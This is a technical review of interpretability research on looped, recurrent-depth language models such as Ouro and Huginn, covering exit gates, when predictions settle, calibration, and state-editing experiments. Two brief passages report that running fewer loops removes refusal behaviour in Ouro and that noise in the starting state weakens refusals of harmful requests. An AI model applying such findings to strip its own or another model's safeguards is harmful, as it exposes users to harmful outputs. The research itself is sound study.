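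The carry loop also worked step by step, but each entity became readable at the position of the relation that produced it, so the results moved along the prompt over the iterations. Decoding only the last token would have missed nearly all the steps. When Liang and colleagues copied an early entity to position 12, the model combined it with the relation at position 13. The resulting entity reached an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.04 for the entity that had followed it in its original place.

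*Inside the Loop*, the study of chains of links, asks how steps and iterations line up. Sesodia and colleagues gave their models the links of a closed chain of 16 nodes in shuffled order, and asked which node lies a certain number of hops from a starting node. They trained linear probes to find each node along the way. For a question with eight hops, the probes found the nodes in sequence, but the pace depended on how many iterations the model had:

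- With 16 iterations of a two-layer block, the model advanced about one hop per iteration in two of three training runs and finished by the twelfth.
- With 8 iterations of four layers, it also averaged about one hop per iteration, but it needed two iterations for the first hop and later made two hops in one.
- With 4 iterations of eight layers, it made several hops in each.

An ordinary 32-layer model could also learn the task when trained at a lower learning rate. In a four-hop question, its intermediate nodes were unreadable in the first 25 layers, then all became readable between layers 26 and 30.

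The researchers also replaced the looped model's state with one from a prompt that had the same chain but a different starting node. In two of three training runs, replacing the state after the second iteration or later always produced the other prompt's answer. This shows that the answer depends on the replaced state, but the test is weaker than the one by Liang and colleagues. The model would have given the same output if the state had carried the other starting node or even a finished answer. When the two prompts had different chains, which would distinguish these possibilities, only one of five runs produced a model that combined them as a sequential computation should.

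Zhang and colleagues found a simple rule for the pace. Their models read a list of operations, such as ways of reordering four objects, and gave the combined effect after each one. The number of operations that a model completed per iteration came close to

v = length of the training inputs / number of iterations in training.

Models trained with as many iterations as operations completed one operation per iteration, and those trained with a quarter as many iterations completed four, so both learned to work just fast enough to finish. According to the paper, ordinary transformers learn a parallel method on these tasks, so sharing weights seems to favour sequential steps. Replacing states caused disruption that spread to later positions at the same pace, which supports this reading.

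If Huginn learned to use its iterations at a similar pace, two short arithmetic operations might take less than one iteration, and readings taken once per iteration would show both results rising together. Huginn may not have learned any fixed pace, though, because its number of iterations varied during training. Sesodia and colleagues point to another reason Lu and colleagues may have found so little. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the logit lens followed every hop in only one training run for each number of iterations, while probes succeeded on four-hop questions in most runs.

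### Correct answers without readable steps

Looped models can also solve problems without going through the expected intermediate results. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that join two facts, like "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". The bridge between the facts, here John Lennon, appears in neither the question nor the answer. Early in training, a model with a four-layer block that ran twice had memorised the answers to its training questions, and the logit lens couldn't reliably decode the bridge. After much longer training, the bridge became readable at a shallower depth than the answer, and the model could also join facts that it had never seen combined.

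The structure of the task matters too. In another of Liang and colleagues' tasks, the model updates a number s with each new multiplier x:

s(k) = (s(k−1) · x(k) + 1) mod M,

where mod M means taking the remainder after division by M. With M = 50 and a multiplier of 10, the values 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so a model that only has to give the final answer doesn't need to tell them apart. On this task with M = 50, the model with input injection gave correct answers on inputs longer than any in training, but the logit lens recovered the earlier values only weakly. When the relations kept all entities distinct, as in the chains described above, the same design made every step readable. A yes-or-no question allows much more of this merging, because a great many intermediate states lead to the same answer.

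A lens may decode a step that the model can no longer use. In the carry loop, Liang and colleagues compared an entity the model had just computed with the same entity some iterations later. The older version still decoded correctly 97% of the time, but when they moved it to a place where the model should have applied the next relation, the score for the right result fell from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding one fixed vector to the state raised the score to 0.70. The vector marked whether an entity was ready for the next step, which the decoded token doesn't show.

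These small models were trained on problems of every length, with a definite result at each step. Huginn and Ouro were trained on ordinary text, which rarely provides either, so they may not have learned to compute in the same way. The state replacement with two arithmetic problems would test this if researchers applied it at every token, not just the last. Timing would also matter in Huginn, because its states follow the injected prompt within about two iterations, and the model may recompute the original intermediate result before it uses the replacement.

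## When does a looped model settle on its answer, and does its stopping gate show it?

A researcher can decode a looped model's prediction after each iteration and note when it stops changing, even if the iterations contain no readable steps of reasoning. In released models with an exit gate, the gate's output often doesn't match when the prediction settles, so it isn't a reliable sign that the answer is ready or a reliable measure of how much computation the answer needed.

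### How a model can choose its own depth

In Graves's Adaptive Computation Time, a small component reads the state s(n) after each step and gives a halting score h(n) between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step N at which the scores add up to almost 1:

h(1) + h(2) + ... + h(N) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small constant. The scores then serve as weights, and the last step gets whatever is needed to make them sum to exactly 1. With scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the network stops at the third step and the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Its output is the weighted average of the three states, so decoding only the state at the last step would not reproduce its prediction. A penalty on the number of steps discourages the network from running longer than it needs to.

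Andrea Banino and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities in PonderNet (2021). Here λ(n) is the probability of stopping at step n if the network hasn't stopped already, which makes the overall probability of stopping there

p(n) = λ(n) · (1 − λ(1)) · ... · (1 − λ(n−1)).

The scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 now give probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.24, with 0.16 left for later steps. PonderNet makes a separate prediction at each step instead of averaging its states, and training weights each prediction's loss by p(n).

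Ouro's gate uses the same formula, with the fourth loop taking all the remaining probability. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, describe its two stages of training. In the first, the gate and the rest of the model train together. In the second, the developers freeze the model and train only the gate, using the amount by which each loop reduces the loss:

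gain(t) = max(0, L(t−1) − L(t)).

They convert this gain into a target between "stop" and "continue", so the gate learns to estimate whether another loop will make the next token of the text more likely.

Wang and Reid recorded the gate of Ouro-2.6B on Wikipedia text. The table's last column gives the gate outputs for a token whose probabilities exactly match the average.

| Loop | Mean probability of stopping here | Cumulative probability | Gate output λ |
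|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.00 | not used |

The expected exit is

1 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.14 + 3 × 0.34 + 4 × 0.49 = 3.29 loops.

Wang and Reid's conclusion that the model would stop at the third loop for a third of tokens doesn't follow from the average distribution. Ouro stops when the cumulative probability reaches the threshold q. If every token had the average distribution, a threshold of 0.5 would stop all of them after the third loop, and 0.9 would stop them all after the fourth. Finding the share that stops at each loop requires applying the threshold to each token separately.

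Mixture-of-Recursions, which Sangmin Bae and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the gate with a router that decides how many iterations each token gets. In one version, the router scores all the tokens in a text before each iteration, and only the highest-scoring share of them continues. In the other, it assigns each token a fixed number of iterations at the start. In the first version, a token's depth depends on how it ranks against the other tokens, so the same word could get more iterations in an easy text than in a hard one.

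### Comparing tokens that stop at different depths

Early stopping makes average accuracy by iteration misleading, because the tokens still running at later iterations are not a random sample. Suppose 60 of 100 tokens are easy and stop after the second iteration, with 90% of their predictions correct. For the other 40, 40% of predictions are correct at the second iteration and 50% at the third. Accuracy over all 100 tokens is 70% at the second iteration. Accuracy over the 40 tokens that reach the third iteration is 50%, which looks like a decline even though the predictions for those tokens improved. Carrying forward the predictions of the stopped tokens gives the accuracy over all 100 tokens at the third iteration, which is 74%.

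Olszowiec and colleagues avoided this problem by running every token to the last iteration and recording separately when the gate would have stopped it. Every token then has a state at every iteration, so researchers can align tokens by iteration number or by distance from the gate's stopping point. To compare models that run for different numbers of iterations, Olszowiec and colleagues also plotted results against the fraction of the run completed.

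When a token stops early, later tokens have to attend to a less processed context, an effect that full runs don't show. In Huginn, later tokens use the stopped token's deepest cache entry. The Universal Transformer copies the stopped token's state forward, so it stays available at every later step. In one version of Mixture-of-Recursions, the third iteration attends only to tokens that also reached the third iteration, while another version reuses the first iteration's keys and values throughout. Olszowiec and colleagues did not test whether errors spread from tokens that stop too soon.

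### When the top prediction stops changing

The decision iteration is the first iteration after which a token's top prediction no longer changes. For ordinary transformers, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) uses the corresponding term "prediction depth", which Baldock and colleagues coined in 2021.

Olszowiec and colleagues measured it on the models' own answers to competition math, school math, simple arithmetic, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The first-iteration shares in the table are averages over these four sets. The layer count includes any prelude and coda. The last column shows how much of the total change in the output distribution came after the decision iteration.

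| Model | Layers before the first prediction | Answer tokens final after iteration 1 | Iteration by which 90% are final | Change after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 80% | 2–5 | 77% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 24 | 76% | 2–4 | 73% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 89% | 1–2 | 82% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 48 | 85% | 2–3 | 80% |
| Parcae-1.3B | 24 | 88% | 2–3 | 86% |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 14 | 88% | 1–2 | 88% |
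| LoopUS-1.7B | 28 | 33% | 2 | 35% |
| Huginn-0125 | 8 | 33% | 8–11 | 46% |

Huginn is the only model that settles on its answer gradually, but it also has the fewest layers per iteration. By iterations 8 to 11, its tokens have passed through 36 to 48 layers including the coda, about as many as Ouro-2.6B runs in its first loop. Layer count can't fully explain the difference, because the retrofitted OLMo-2 model needs only 14 layers to settle, while LoopUS's first prediction is poor even after 28.

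These figures don't mean that most later iterations are unnecessary. An answer token counts as final when it matches the token the model chooses after a full run, whether or not that token is correct. The context also consists of tokens that the model chose after a full run. If Ouro-2.6B stopped after one loop for every token, and each token independently had an 89% chance of staying the same, only about 10% of 20-token passages would be unchanged. One different token could then change the rest of the answer.

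On prompt tokens, Olszowiec and colleagues could compare predictions with the true text. In Ouro, Parcae and the OLMo-2 model, the top prediction after the first iteration was already final for only 61–77% of these tokens. A model's own answer is easier to predict because it is made of the tokens the model ranked highest. In Huginn, however, the top prediction after the first iteration was final for more prompt tokens (53%) than answer tokens (33%).

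### Why the gate fires late

Olszowiec and colleagues counted the gate as firing at the first iteration from which its output λ stays above 0.5. By this measure, the gates of the four Ouro models fire 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the decision. In Ouro-2.6B, the decision comes at iteration 1.44 on average and the gate fires at 4.78. In LoopUS, the decision comes at iteration 2.05 and the gate fires at 18.66, close to the maximum of 20.

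For Ouro, the measure exaggerates the delay users would see. Ouro's stopping rule adds up probabilities, so a gate that gave 0.3 at every loop would reach a cumulative probability of 0.51 after the second loop, even though no single output exceeded 0.5. Olszowiec and colleagues also ran Ouro for six loops, although its gate was trained on four, and all the average firing points lie beyond the fourth loop. If the expected exit of 3.29 loops on Wikipedia text were used instead, the delay in Ouro-2.6B would be nearer two loops, though the two measurements come from different texts.

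Some delay is also reasonable given what the gate learned to predict. If the probability of the correct token rises from 0.60 to 0.95, the top prediction stays the same but the loss falls by 0.46 nats. The gate's second training stage rewards continuing in such a case. The gate must also act without the results of later iterations, which could still change the top prediction, whereas a researcher identifies the decision iteration only after seeing the whole run.

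Scores can change a great deal without changing the winner, as Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, show for multiple-choice questions. Suppose answer A has a score of −1.0 and answer B has −1.5, and that by the end of the run they have −0.2 and −2.5. A's lead has grown from 0.5 to 2.3. But a test that looks only at the size of the changes has to allow for the worst case, in which A loses as much as any score changed and B gains as much. It can declare A safe only if

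A's lead > 2 × the largest change in any score.

Here the largest change is 1.0, so A fails the test even though no other answer could have overtaken it. A large change doesn't affect which answer wins if it moves all the scores together, increases the lead or raises the score of an answer that is too far behind to catch up.

Luo and Yu compared the loop at which this cautious test passes with the first loop at which the eventual answer leads. For Ouro-1.4B on MMLU, the eventual answer first led after an average of 1.8 of 4 loops, while the test passed after 3.1. For Huginn, checked at every eighth iteration, the averages were 12 and 22 of 32. Both tests use the final scores, so a model couldn't apply them during a run. But the gap between them shows why a rule that waits for the scores to stop changing will often keep a model looping long after the answer is fixed.

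### Accuracy and calibration by iteration

The true next token is known for prompt tokens, so they can also be used to test whether later iterations improve predictions. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six loops and Huginn for 16 iterations on five sets of prompts. They chose the best iteration separately for each set and averaged the results over the five sets.

| Model | Accuracy: first / best / last | Wrong at first, right at last | Right at first, wrong at last | Calibration error: first / last |
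|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4 / 60.5 / 58.0% | 7.0% | 2.4% | 0.181 / 0.087 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1 / 60.4 / 60.2% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.164 / 0.080 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4 / 50.5 / 46.3% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 0.132 / 0.181 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6 / 48.6 / 45.2% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 0.136 / 0.213 |
| Huginn-0125 | 45.4 / 62.2 / 62.0% | 19.1% | 2.5% | 0.117 / 0.079 |

Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The researchers sort the tokens by the probability of the top prediction and divide them into 15 groups of nearly equal size. They then average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups:

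error = Σ (share of tokens in group) × |mean confidence − accuracy|.

If a group has a mean confidence of 0.8 and 60% of its predictions are right, its gap is 0.2.

The base Ouro models are most accurate at the third or fourth loop and decline slightly beyond their training depth. Huginn makes 95% of its gain by iterations 8 to 10 and then stays level. In the Thinking models, later loops introduce more errors than they correct. Researchers call this overthinking, a term Kaya and colleagues used in 2019 for ordinary networks whose later layers lose a right answer that earlier layers had. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, *Think-at-Hard* by Fu and colleagues also found that extra iterations can overwrite correct predictions.

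Olszowiec and colleagues write that the Thinking models get worse with every iteration, but between the first and fifth loops the smaller one improves from 40% to 48% on questions about text passages and from 49% to 52% on school math problems. The test also measures how well the models predict the wording of a prompt. Reasoning training optimises the answers a model writes, so worse predictions of a user's wording needn't mean worse reasoning.

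For 3–11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration predicts the right token but the last one doesn't. Some of these cases may be luck, since a prediction that alternates between plausible tokens has several chances to be right. A majority vote over iterations never did better than the best single iteration.

### Agreement with the final answer

If a prediction already matches the final one, stopping early saves computation without changing the output, though the output may still be wrong. Luo and Yu distinguished agreement with the final answer from correctness in Huginn, comparing the leading answer at several iterations with the answer at iteration 32 on 128 MMLU questions.

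| Iteration | Wrong, later corrected | Correct, later wrong | Changed to another wrong answer | Same as final and correct | Same as final and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 20 | 47 |
| 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 40 | 68 |
| 31 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 44 | 80 |

At iteration 16, 84% of the answers match the final ones, but only 36% are correct. Accuracy rises by 13 percentage points between iterations 4 and 32, but answers that change most often go from one wrong answer to another. After iteration 16, the net change in accuracy is too small to distinguish from zero.

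Huginn answers 27 of 128 ARC-Challenge science questions correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Its agreement with its final answer still rises to 77% by iteration 16, which shows that a model can settle steadily on answers that are no better than guesses. This test required the model to choose the letter of an answer. Huginn did better in a separate test on 32 questions that scored the full text of each answer, so its letter choices may be a poor measure of its scientific knowledge.

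### Do harder problems take more iterations?

Wang and Reid found that the answers to a few riddles and sums became readable later when the problems seemed harder, and they conclude that difficulty affects depth in both Ouro and Huginn. Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no effect across 270 competition problems with five official difficulty levels. The number of times the top prediction changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels in every model. The loop at which the gate's output peaked rose by only 0.08 in Ouro-1.4B and stayed flat in the other Ouro models.

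The larger sample is stronger evidence about average tokens, but a problem's level is a poor measure of how difficult each token is. The solution to a hard problem still consists mostly of routine words and copied symbols. If the prediction changed two more times for 3% of the tokens, the average would rise by only 0.06, which is within the reported range. Models can also handle a harder problem by writing a longer solution, with about the same amount of work per token.

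Difficulty has a clearer effect when it is concentrated in a short answer. In simple arithmetic, Huginn's top prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers. Popescu and colleagues trained small looped models on sums in prefix notation, with up to ten operations and a single answer. At each of six loops, the models were less certain about expressions with more operations, and the rank correlation between uncertainty and the number of operations averaged 0.98 to 1.00. The distance that the hidden state moved correlated less strongly with the number of operations, at 0.35 or 0.69 depending on how the training weighted the loops. Measures based on the prediction may therefore detect difficulty that measures of hidden-state movement miss.

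Results by subject are harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn when the distributions from two successive iterations differed by less than 0.0005 nats. It needed an average of 3.5 more iterations on questions about moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Moral scenarios aren't obviously harder, and the subjects also differ in vocabulary and style. Huginn also improved at different rates on whole benchmarks, which likewise differ in more than difficulty. Of its improvement between 4 and 32 iterations, about 90% came by the eighth iteration on SciQ, a set of simple science questions, but only 24% on MMLU.

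The evidence suggests that some individual predictions need more iterations when the calculation behind them is longer, but released models don't visibly run their loops differently on hard problems as a whole. A better test would have Ouro and Huginn answer problems of graded difficulty without writing out their reasoning, and measure the decision iteration only at the answer tokens.

### Gates compared with simple stopping rules

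Popescu and colleagues asked whether a trained gate is better than a rule that stops once the prediction looks certain. They first trained small arithmetic models without a gate, using fixed weights for the loss at each loop. One set of weights began at 0.30 for the first loop and fell to 0.07 for the fifth, with the remaining 0.17 on the sixth. They then stopped each run when the gap between the two highest logits passed a threshold.

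This method reached 95% accuracy with an average of 1.4 loops. Models trained with a gate and the same target distribution over loops needed 2.8 loops when the gate was linear and 3.6 when it was a small neural network. Only the model with fixed weights reached 98%.

The problem lay mainly in the states, not in the gate's ability to choose among them. A new gate trained on the frozen states of the fixed-weight model worked well, but one trained on the frozen states of the jointly trained model did no better than the original gate. During joint training, a loop that the gate gives little probability also contributes little to the loss, so its state may never become good enough to decode. A gate can therefore affect which intermediate states a researcher can read, even if the researcher ignores its stopping decisions.

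On the released Ouro models, the gate and simple stopping rules perform more similarly. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with the best of several simple rules on six benchmarks and two model sizes, choosing thresholds on separate questions. The simple rule was more accurate in 5 of the 12 comparisons, used fewer loops in 7 and did both in 3. On HellaSwag, for example, Ouro-1.4B scored 72.8% with 3.94 loops under the gate and 72.9% with 3.13 loops under a rule based on how much the hidden state moves. But Ouro-2.6B scored nearly the same under both methods and used fewer loops with the gate, 2.93 compared with 3.69 under the best simple rule. Most differences in accuracy are small and come from single runs, so neither method is clearly better.

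### The gate as a measure of effort or confidence

The loop at which a gate stops a token shows how much computation the model used on it, but is a poor measure of how much the token required, because most answer tokens reach their final top prediction long before the gate stops them. The exit loop also depends on the threshold the user sets. The gate's outputs at each loop are more informative, but even these hardly differ between easy and hard math problems.

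Ouro's gate estimates the benefit of another loop, so it doesn't measure confidence either. That benefit can be small when the model is almost certain, but also when the next token is unpredictable and more computation won't help. For example, the model may be very unsure when predicting a person's name at the start of a story, but stopping is still the best decision.

Olszowiec and colleagues also observed gate output and confidence moving in opposite directions. When they added strong noise to the starting state of Ouro-2.6B, fewer tokens had a gate output above 0.5 from the third loop on. But the Ouro models' average probability for their top predictions rose from about 0.8 without the noise to about 0.9 with it, while their answers turned into broken or unrelated text. In this case, the lower gate output was a better warning than confidence. The noise was far outside anything the models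 saw in training, though, so the result is weak evidence of how the gate would respond to an ordinary mistake.

The decoded probability is the more direct measure of confidence, provided that researchers check its calibration at the iteration they are studying. In Ouro-1.4B, calibration error falls to a low of 0.057 and rises to 0.087 by the sixth loop, so a probability of 0.8 isn't equally reliable at every loop. The decoded probability also describes only the next token, and a model can assign high probability to every token in a wrong answer.

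## Where must an intervention be applied to change a looped model's answer?

Information that can be read from a state may not affect the answer, so researchers also edit states and check whether the answer changes. In a looped model, the result depends on which iterations they edit. An edit that changes the answer when applied at several iterations may have no effect when applied only at a single early one.

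### One edit or many

A hook that edits layer 30 in Ouro-2.6B makes four edits, one per loop, unless the researcher restricts it to a single loop. Disabling an attention head by changing its weights always disables it in all four loops, because the loops share those weights.

Repeated edits can add up. If a hook adds a vector v at each loop, the total after four loops is 4v in a model that carries its whole old state forward. In a model that carries only half of it forward, the total stays below 2v no matter how many loops it runs. The same steering strength can therefore be mild in one looped model and far too strong in another.

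How long a single edit lasts depends on how the prompt enters the loop. If a researcher replaced every token's state at the end of one of Ouro's loops with the states from another prompt of the same length, the rest of the run would match the other prompt's. Huginn would feed in the original encoded prompt again at the next iteration, which would pull the state back toward the original run's.

Most interventions change much less than the whole state. They leave other information about the prompt in place, so even Ouro's later loops may be able to recompute the original answer.

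### Swapping one concept for another

Wang and Reid edited states along Jacobian-lens directions, each of which stands for one word. Their concept swap takes the part of the state that represents one concept and turns it towards another. In its simplest form, the edit is

h ← h − a d(old) + a d(new), with a = h · d(old),

where d(old) and d(new) are the directions of the two concepts, both of length 1. For example, if a question about a currency depends on Italy, a researcher could swap Italy for Japan. The swap succeeds only if the model then names Japan's currency, so any other new answer counts as a failure.

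Wang and Reid ran 192 trials on each model, divided equally among countries, months, animals and numbers. They edited the states of all tokens across a range of layers. In Qwen3.6-27B, the ordinary transformer, they edited layers 24 to 48, and the swap succeeded in 42% of trials. In Ouro-2.6B, they edited the middle layers of loops 2, 3 and 4, using each loop's own lens, and the swap succeeded in 38% of trials. Editing only one of these loops succeeded less often.

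| Loops edited in Ouro-2.6B | Countries (of 48) | Months (of 48) | Animals (of 48) | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| 3 only | not given | not given | not given | 29% |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |

Wang and Reid conclude that an edit to Ouro has to cover every remaining loop. Their results for countries don't fit this rule, because editing loop 2 alone worked almost as often as editing all three loops. Nearly all the benefit of editing all three came from months and animals.

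The similarity between concepts may explain part of this. The directions for two months have an average cosine of 0.67, and those for two countries 0.36. In the formula above, the old concept keeps a share of its strength equal to this cosine, so about two-thirds of the old month would remain after a swap, but only about a third of the old country. Numbers, with a cosine of 0.64, never changed in either looped model. But animals have a cosine of 0.39, close to that of countries, and were still much harder to swap in a single loop.

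When Wang and Reid doubled the strength of the edit in all three loops, success fell from 38% to 7%. They don't report a stronger edit in a single loop, so one loop might be enough at some other strength.

### Why early and late edits fail in Ouro

To see why the shorter edits failed, Wang and Reid decoded the state at the end of each loop and tracked the ranks of the original and new answers. Without an edit, the original answer had a median rank of 1 by the end of the second loop.

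Most failed edits to loop 2 worked at first. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2 but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to rank 1. The later loops had reconstructed the original answer from information that the edit left in the state.

No later loop could undo edits to loop 4, so these edits failed for a different reason. The original answer was already too firmly established for an edit to one loop to displace it. It ranked first when loop 4 began, and in failed trials the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

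In the successful trials with edits in all three loops, the original answer fell to a median rank of 294 by the end of the run. The repeated edits kept the original answer from recovering and gave the new answer time to build up.

Wang and Reid write that loop 3 falls between the two extremes, as their account requires, but its success rate of 29% is higher than the rates for loop 2 (21%) and loop 4 (25%). This could still fit their account, because an edit to loop 3 is followed by one fewer loop than an edit to loop 2, and the answer may be less established at loop 3 than at loop 4. But the 95% confidence intervals for the three rates overlap, so the trials don't clearly show that loop 3 is the best single place to edit. The ranks are stronger evidence for the two causes of failure than the success rates are.

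### Huginn's last window

A Jacobian lens for Huginn works only for the one or two iterations before its target, a stretch Wang and Reid call a window. They made their swaps in the last three windows of a 16-iteration run, and the answer changed as intended in 25 of 192 trials (13%). Editing only the last window gave the same number of successes in every category as editing all three, while editing only the second-to-last window gave 5 successes (3%).

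They explain this partly by the limited range of each lens, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they edited each window with directions from its own lens. The edit to the earlier window probably fades before the run ends, because Huginn receives the original prompt again at every remaining iteration. Stopping the run right after the earlier window would test this. If the edit worked there, the later iterations must normally undo it.

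Huginn's low success rate is weaker evidence about its internal states than it seems, because a swap can't produce the right answer about Japan if the model doesn't know that answer. Without any edit, Huginn answered only 28 of 64 questions correctly (44%), compared with 42 of 64 (66%) for Ouro. If these baselines are rough upper limits, the swaps achieved about 30% of the possible successes in Huginn and 58% in Ouro.

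Wang and Reid give no baseline for Qwen on these questions, so Ouro's similar success rate doesn't prove that its concepts are equally easy to swap. They do give baselines for another swap test, which uses two-step questions.

| Model | Correct without an edit (of 90) | Successful swaps (of 90) | Successes relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57 | 47 | 82% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 43 | 26 | 60% |
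| Huginn-0125 | 25 | 5 | 20% |

On this test, Qwen is clearly ahead of Ouro, even after allowing for its higher baseline. Huginn's percentage is very uncertain because it is based on so few correct answers.

### Removing one direction or ten

An ablation removes part of the state without putting anything in its place. For a single direction d of length 1, the edit is

h ← h − (h · d) d.

Wang and Reid used only questions that each model had answered correctly, which avoids the problem of low baselines. They first removed the direction of the concept the question was about. Then, at each layer and token, they removed the ten lens directions that best reconstructed the state there in an unedited run. The table shows how many answers remained correct.

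| Removed | Place | Ouro-2.6B (of 42) | Huginn-0125 (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | all edited loops or windows | 30 | 17 |
| One direction | loop 2, or the second-to-last window | 42 | 28 |
| One direction | last loop or window | 32 | 17 |
| Ten directions | all edited loops or windows | 0 | 1 |
| Ten directions | loop 2, or the second-to-last window | 6 | 27 |
| Ten directions | last loop or window | 0 | 0 |

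Removing one concept's direction in Ouro's second loop changed no answers, but removing the same concept's direction in loop 4 made 10 of the 42 answers wrong. The model can therefore use a concept even when removing it in loop 2 has no effect, evidently because later loops can restore it. They usually can't restore ten directions, since removing ten in loop 2 left only 6 answers correct.

The wider ablation probably removes much of the information that the later loops need for the reconstruction. Ouro can't recover what the edit erases from every token. Huginn can recover it from the repeated prompt, which would explain why 27 of its 28 answers survived the removal of ten directions in the earlier window.

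These results also limit Wang and Reid's claim that an ablation in Ouro has to cover every remaining loop. When they removed one direction in the last loop alone, 32 answers were still correct, compared with 30 when they removed it in all three. Removing ten directions in the last loop alone broke every answer. Including the last loop seems more important for breaking an answer than covering all of them. Replacing an answer is harder, because the model also has to produce a particular new one.

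Removing unrelated or random directions changed few answers or none, so not just any edit has this effect. But the ten chosen directions are the ones that best capture the state, so removing them also changes the state more than removing ten random ones does. A control that removed an equally large part of the state would separate the effect of which directions are removed from the effect of how much is removed.

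A single direction can also affect a whole type of behaviour. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found this for refusals in Ouro in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*.

### Replacing the prompt during a run

Huginn might keep a concept readable by storing it in the state, or by recomputing it from the prompt at each iteration. Wang and Reid tested these possibilities by changing the prompt that enters the core at each iteration while leaving the looped state alone. If the state stored the concept, an answer the model had already found should survive a late change to the prompt.

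In one test, the encoded prompt was multiplied by a constant from a chosen iteration onward. With a constant of 0.75, Huginn's next token stayed the same for seven or eight of the eight prompts, depending on when the change began. With a constant of 0.25 or less, the next token changed for all eight prompts, even when only the last four iterations were affected.

In the second test, Wang and Reid replaced the encoded prompt with that of another question. They used three pairs of prompts and made the replacement in both directions and at several points in the run. The two prompts in each pair differed by one word. Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the new prompt was present for only the last four iterations. The new answer came close to the top rank within about four iterations.

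Weakening the prompt is the less convincing test. It gives the core an input unlike those it received in training, so the model may malfunction. Replacing the prompt avoids much of this problem, since the new prompt is an ordinary input. But replacement alone doesn't rule out a store that the model overwrites whenever the prompt conflicts with it. Together, the two tests make continual recomputation the more likely explanation, at least for short factual questions like these.

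Huginn recomputes its state at each iteration, but it uses the previous state to do so. Its predictions improve over about ten iterations, which would be impossible if the core ignored that state. The state holds intermediate results, and the encoded prompt, which is supplied again at each iteration, determines the final result. Editing the encoded prompt can therefore produce a lasting change, whereas an edit to the state alone has to come near the end of the run to change the answer.

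### Reporting a swapped or inserted concept

Wang and Reid also tested whether a model would name a concept that they had put into its state. In the first test, the model had already computed a concept and was about to name it when they swapped it for another. The new concept was among the model's top five tokens in 98% of trials with Huginn (124 of 126), 80% with Ouro and 69% with Qwen.

In the second test, they inserted a concept that the model wasn't processing, by adding the concept's direction at increasing strengths, and asked the model what it was thinking of. Ouro gave the inserted concept as its top answer in 31% of cases, and the concept's median rank was 2. In Huginn, none of the 97 inserted concepts reached the top 100 at any strength. Qwen also failed, with a best rank of 173.

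At the strongest setting, the rank of the word "lightning" improved from 7,524 to 8 in Ouro. In Huginn it improved from 15,969 to 3,151, with most of the gain at the weakest setting. The insertion changed Huginn's output distribution, but never enough for the model to output the word.

Wang and Reid suggest that a model needs a loss at every iteration to report inserted concepts, since Ouro is the only one of the three models trained with such a loss. But their comparison table lists inserted concepts as reportable in Gurnee's original study, which used an ordinary transformer. That model has no loops, so a loss at every iteration can't be necessary in general. The experiment leaves open whether it helps a looped model.

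The two tests also edit different tokens. The swap changed every token, including the last one, from which the model predicts its answer. The insertion changed only the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention had to carry the concept to the answer. Huginn's short memory makes this harder, because the concept has to reach the last token before the repeated prompt erases it. The 98% may mainly show that a late edit can replace the word Huginn is about to write. Inserting new concepts at every token, or limiting the swaps to the instruction, would make the comparison fairer.

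### Noise in the starting state

Adding random noise tests how a loop responds to a disturbance with no particular meaning. Olszowiec and colleagues added it to the starting state of the last prompt token in eight looped models and compared the answers with those from undisturbed runs. They measured the noise relative to the length of the state vector.

The Ouro models still gave intact answers when the noise was as large as the state, and LoopUS did when it was up to half as large. At four times the state's size, all five carry loops produced broken text or fluent but off-topic text. The three re-read loops were largely unaffected even by noise fifty times the state's size. Noise also made carry loops refuse harmful requests less reliably.

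Neither the number of iterations nor smoothing explains the difference. LoopUS ran for many iterations and has a smoothing gate, yet it was as fragile as Ouro. Parcae ran for only eight iterations but was as robust as the other re-read loops.

In Parcae, the linear part of the update shrinks a disturbance at every iteration, and the model feeds the prompt in again each time. Noise fifty times the state's size would shrink to a tenth of that size in eight iterations only if each iteration multiplied it by 0.46 or less. This is only a rough guide because the transformer layers also change the disturbance.

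A model that is robust to random noise in its carried state may still be sensitive to an edit that points in the same direction as the injected prompt. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) notes that the carried state in Parcae can strengthen or cancel the prompt if it has a component along the injected vector, and proposes removing that component at every iteration. Random noise in a 1,536-dimensional state has only a small component in that direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, but a deliberate edit could have a much larger one.

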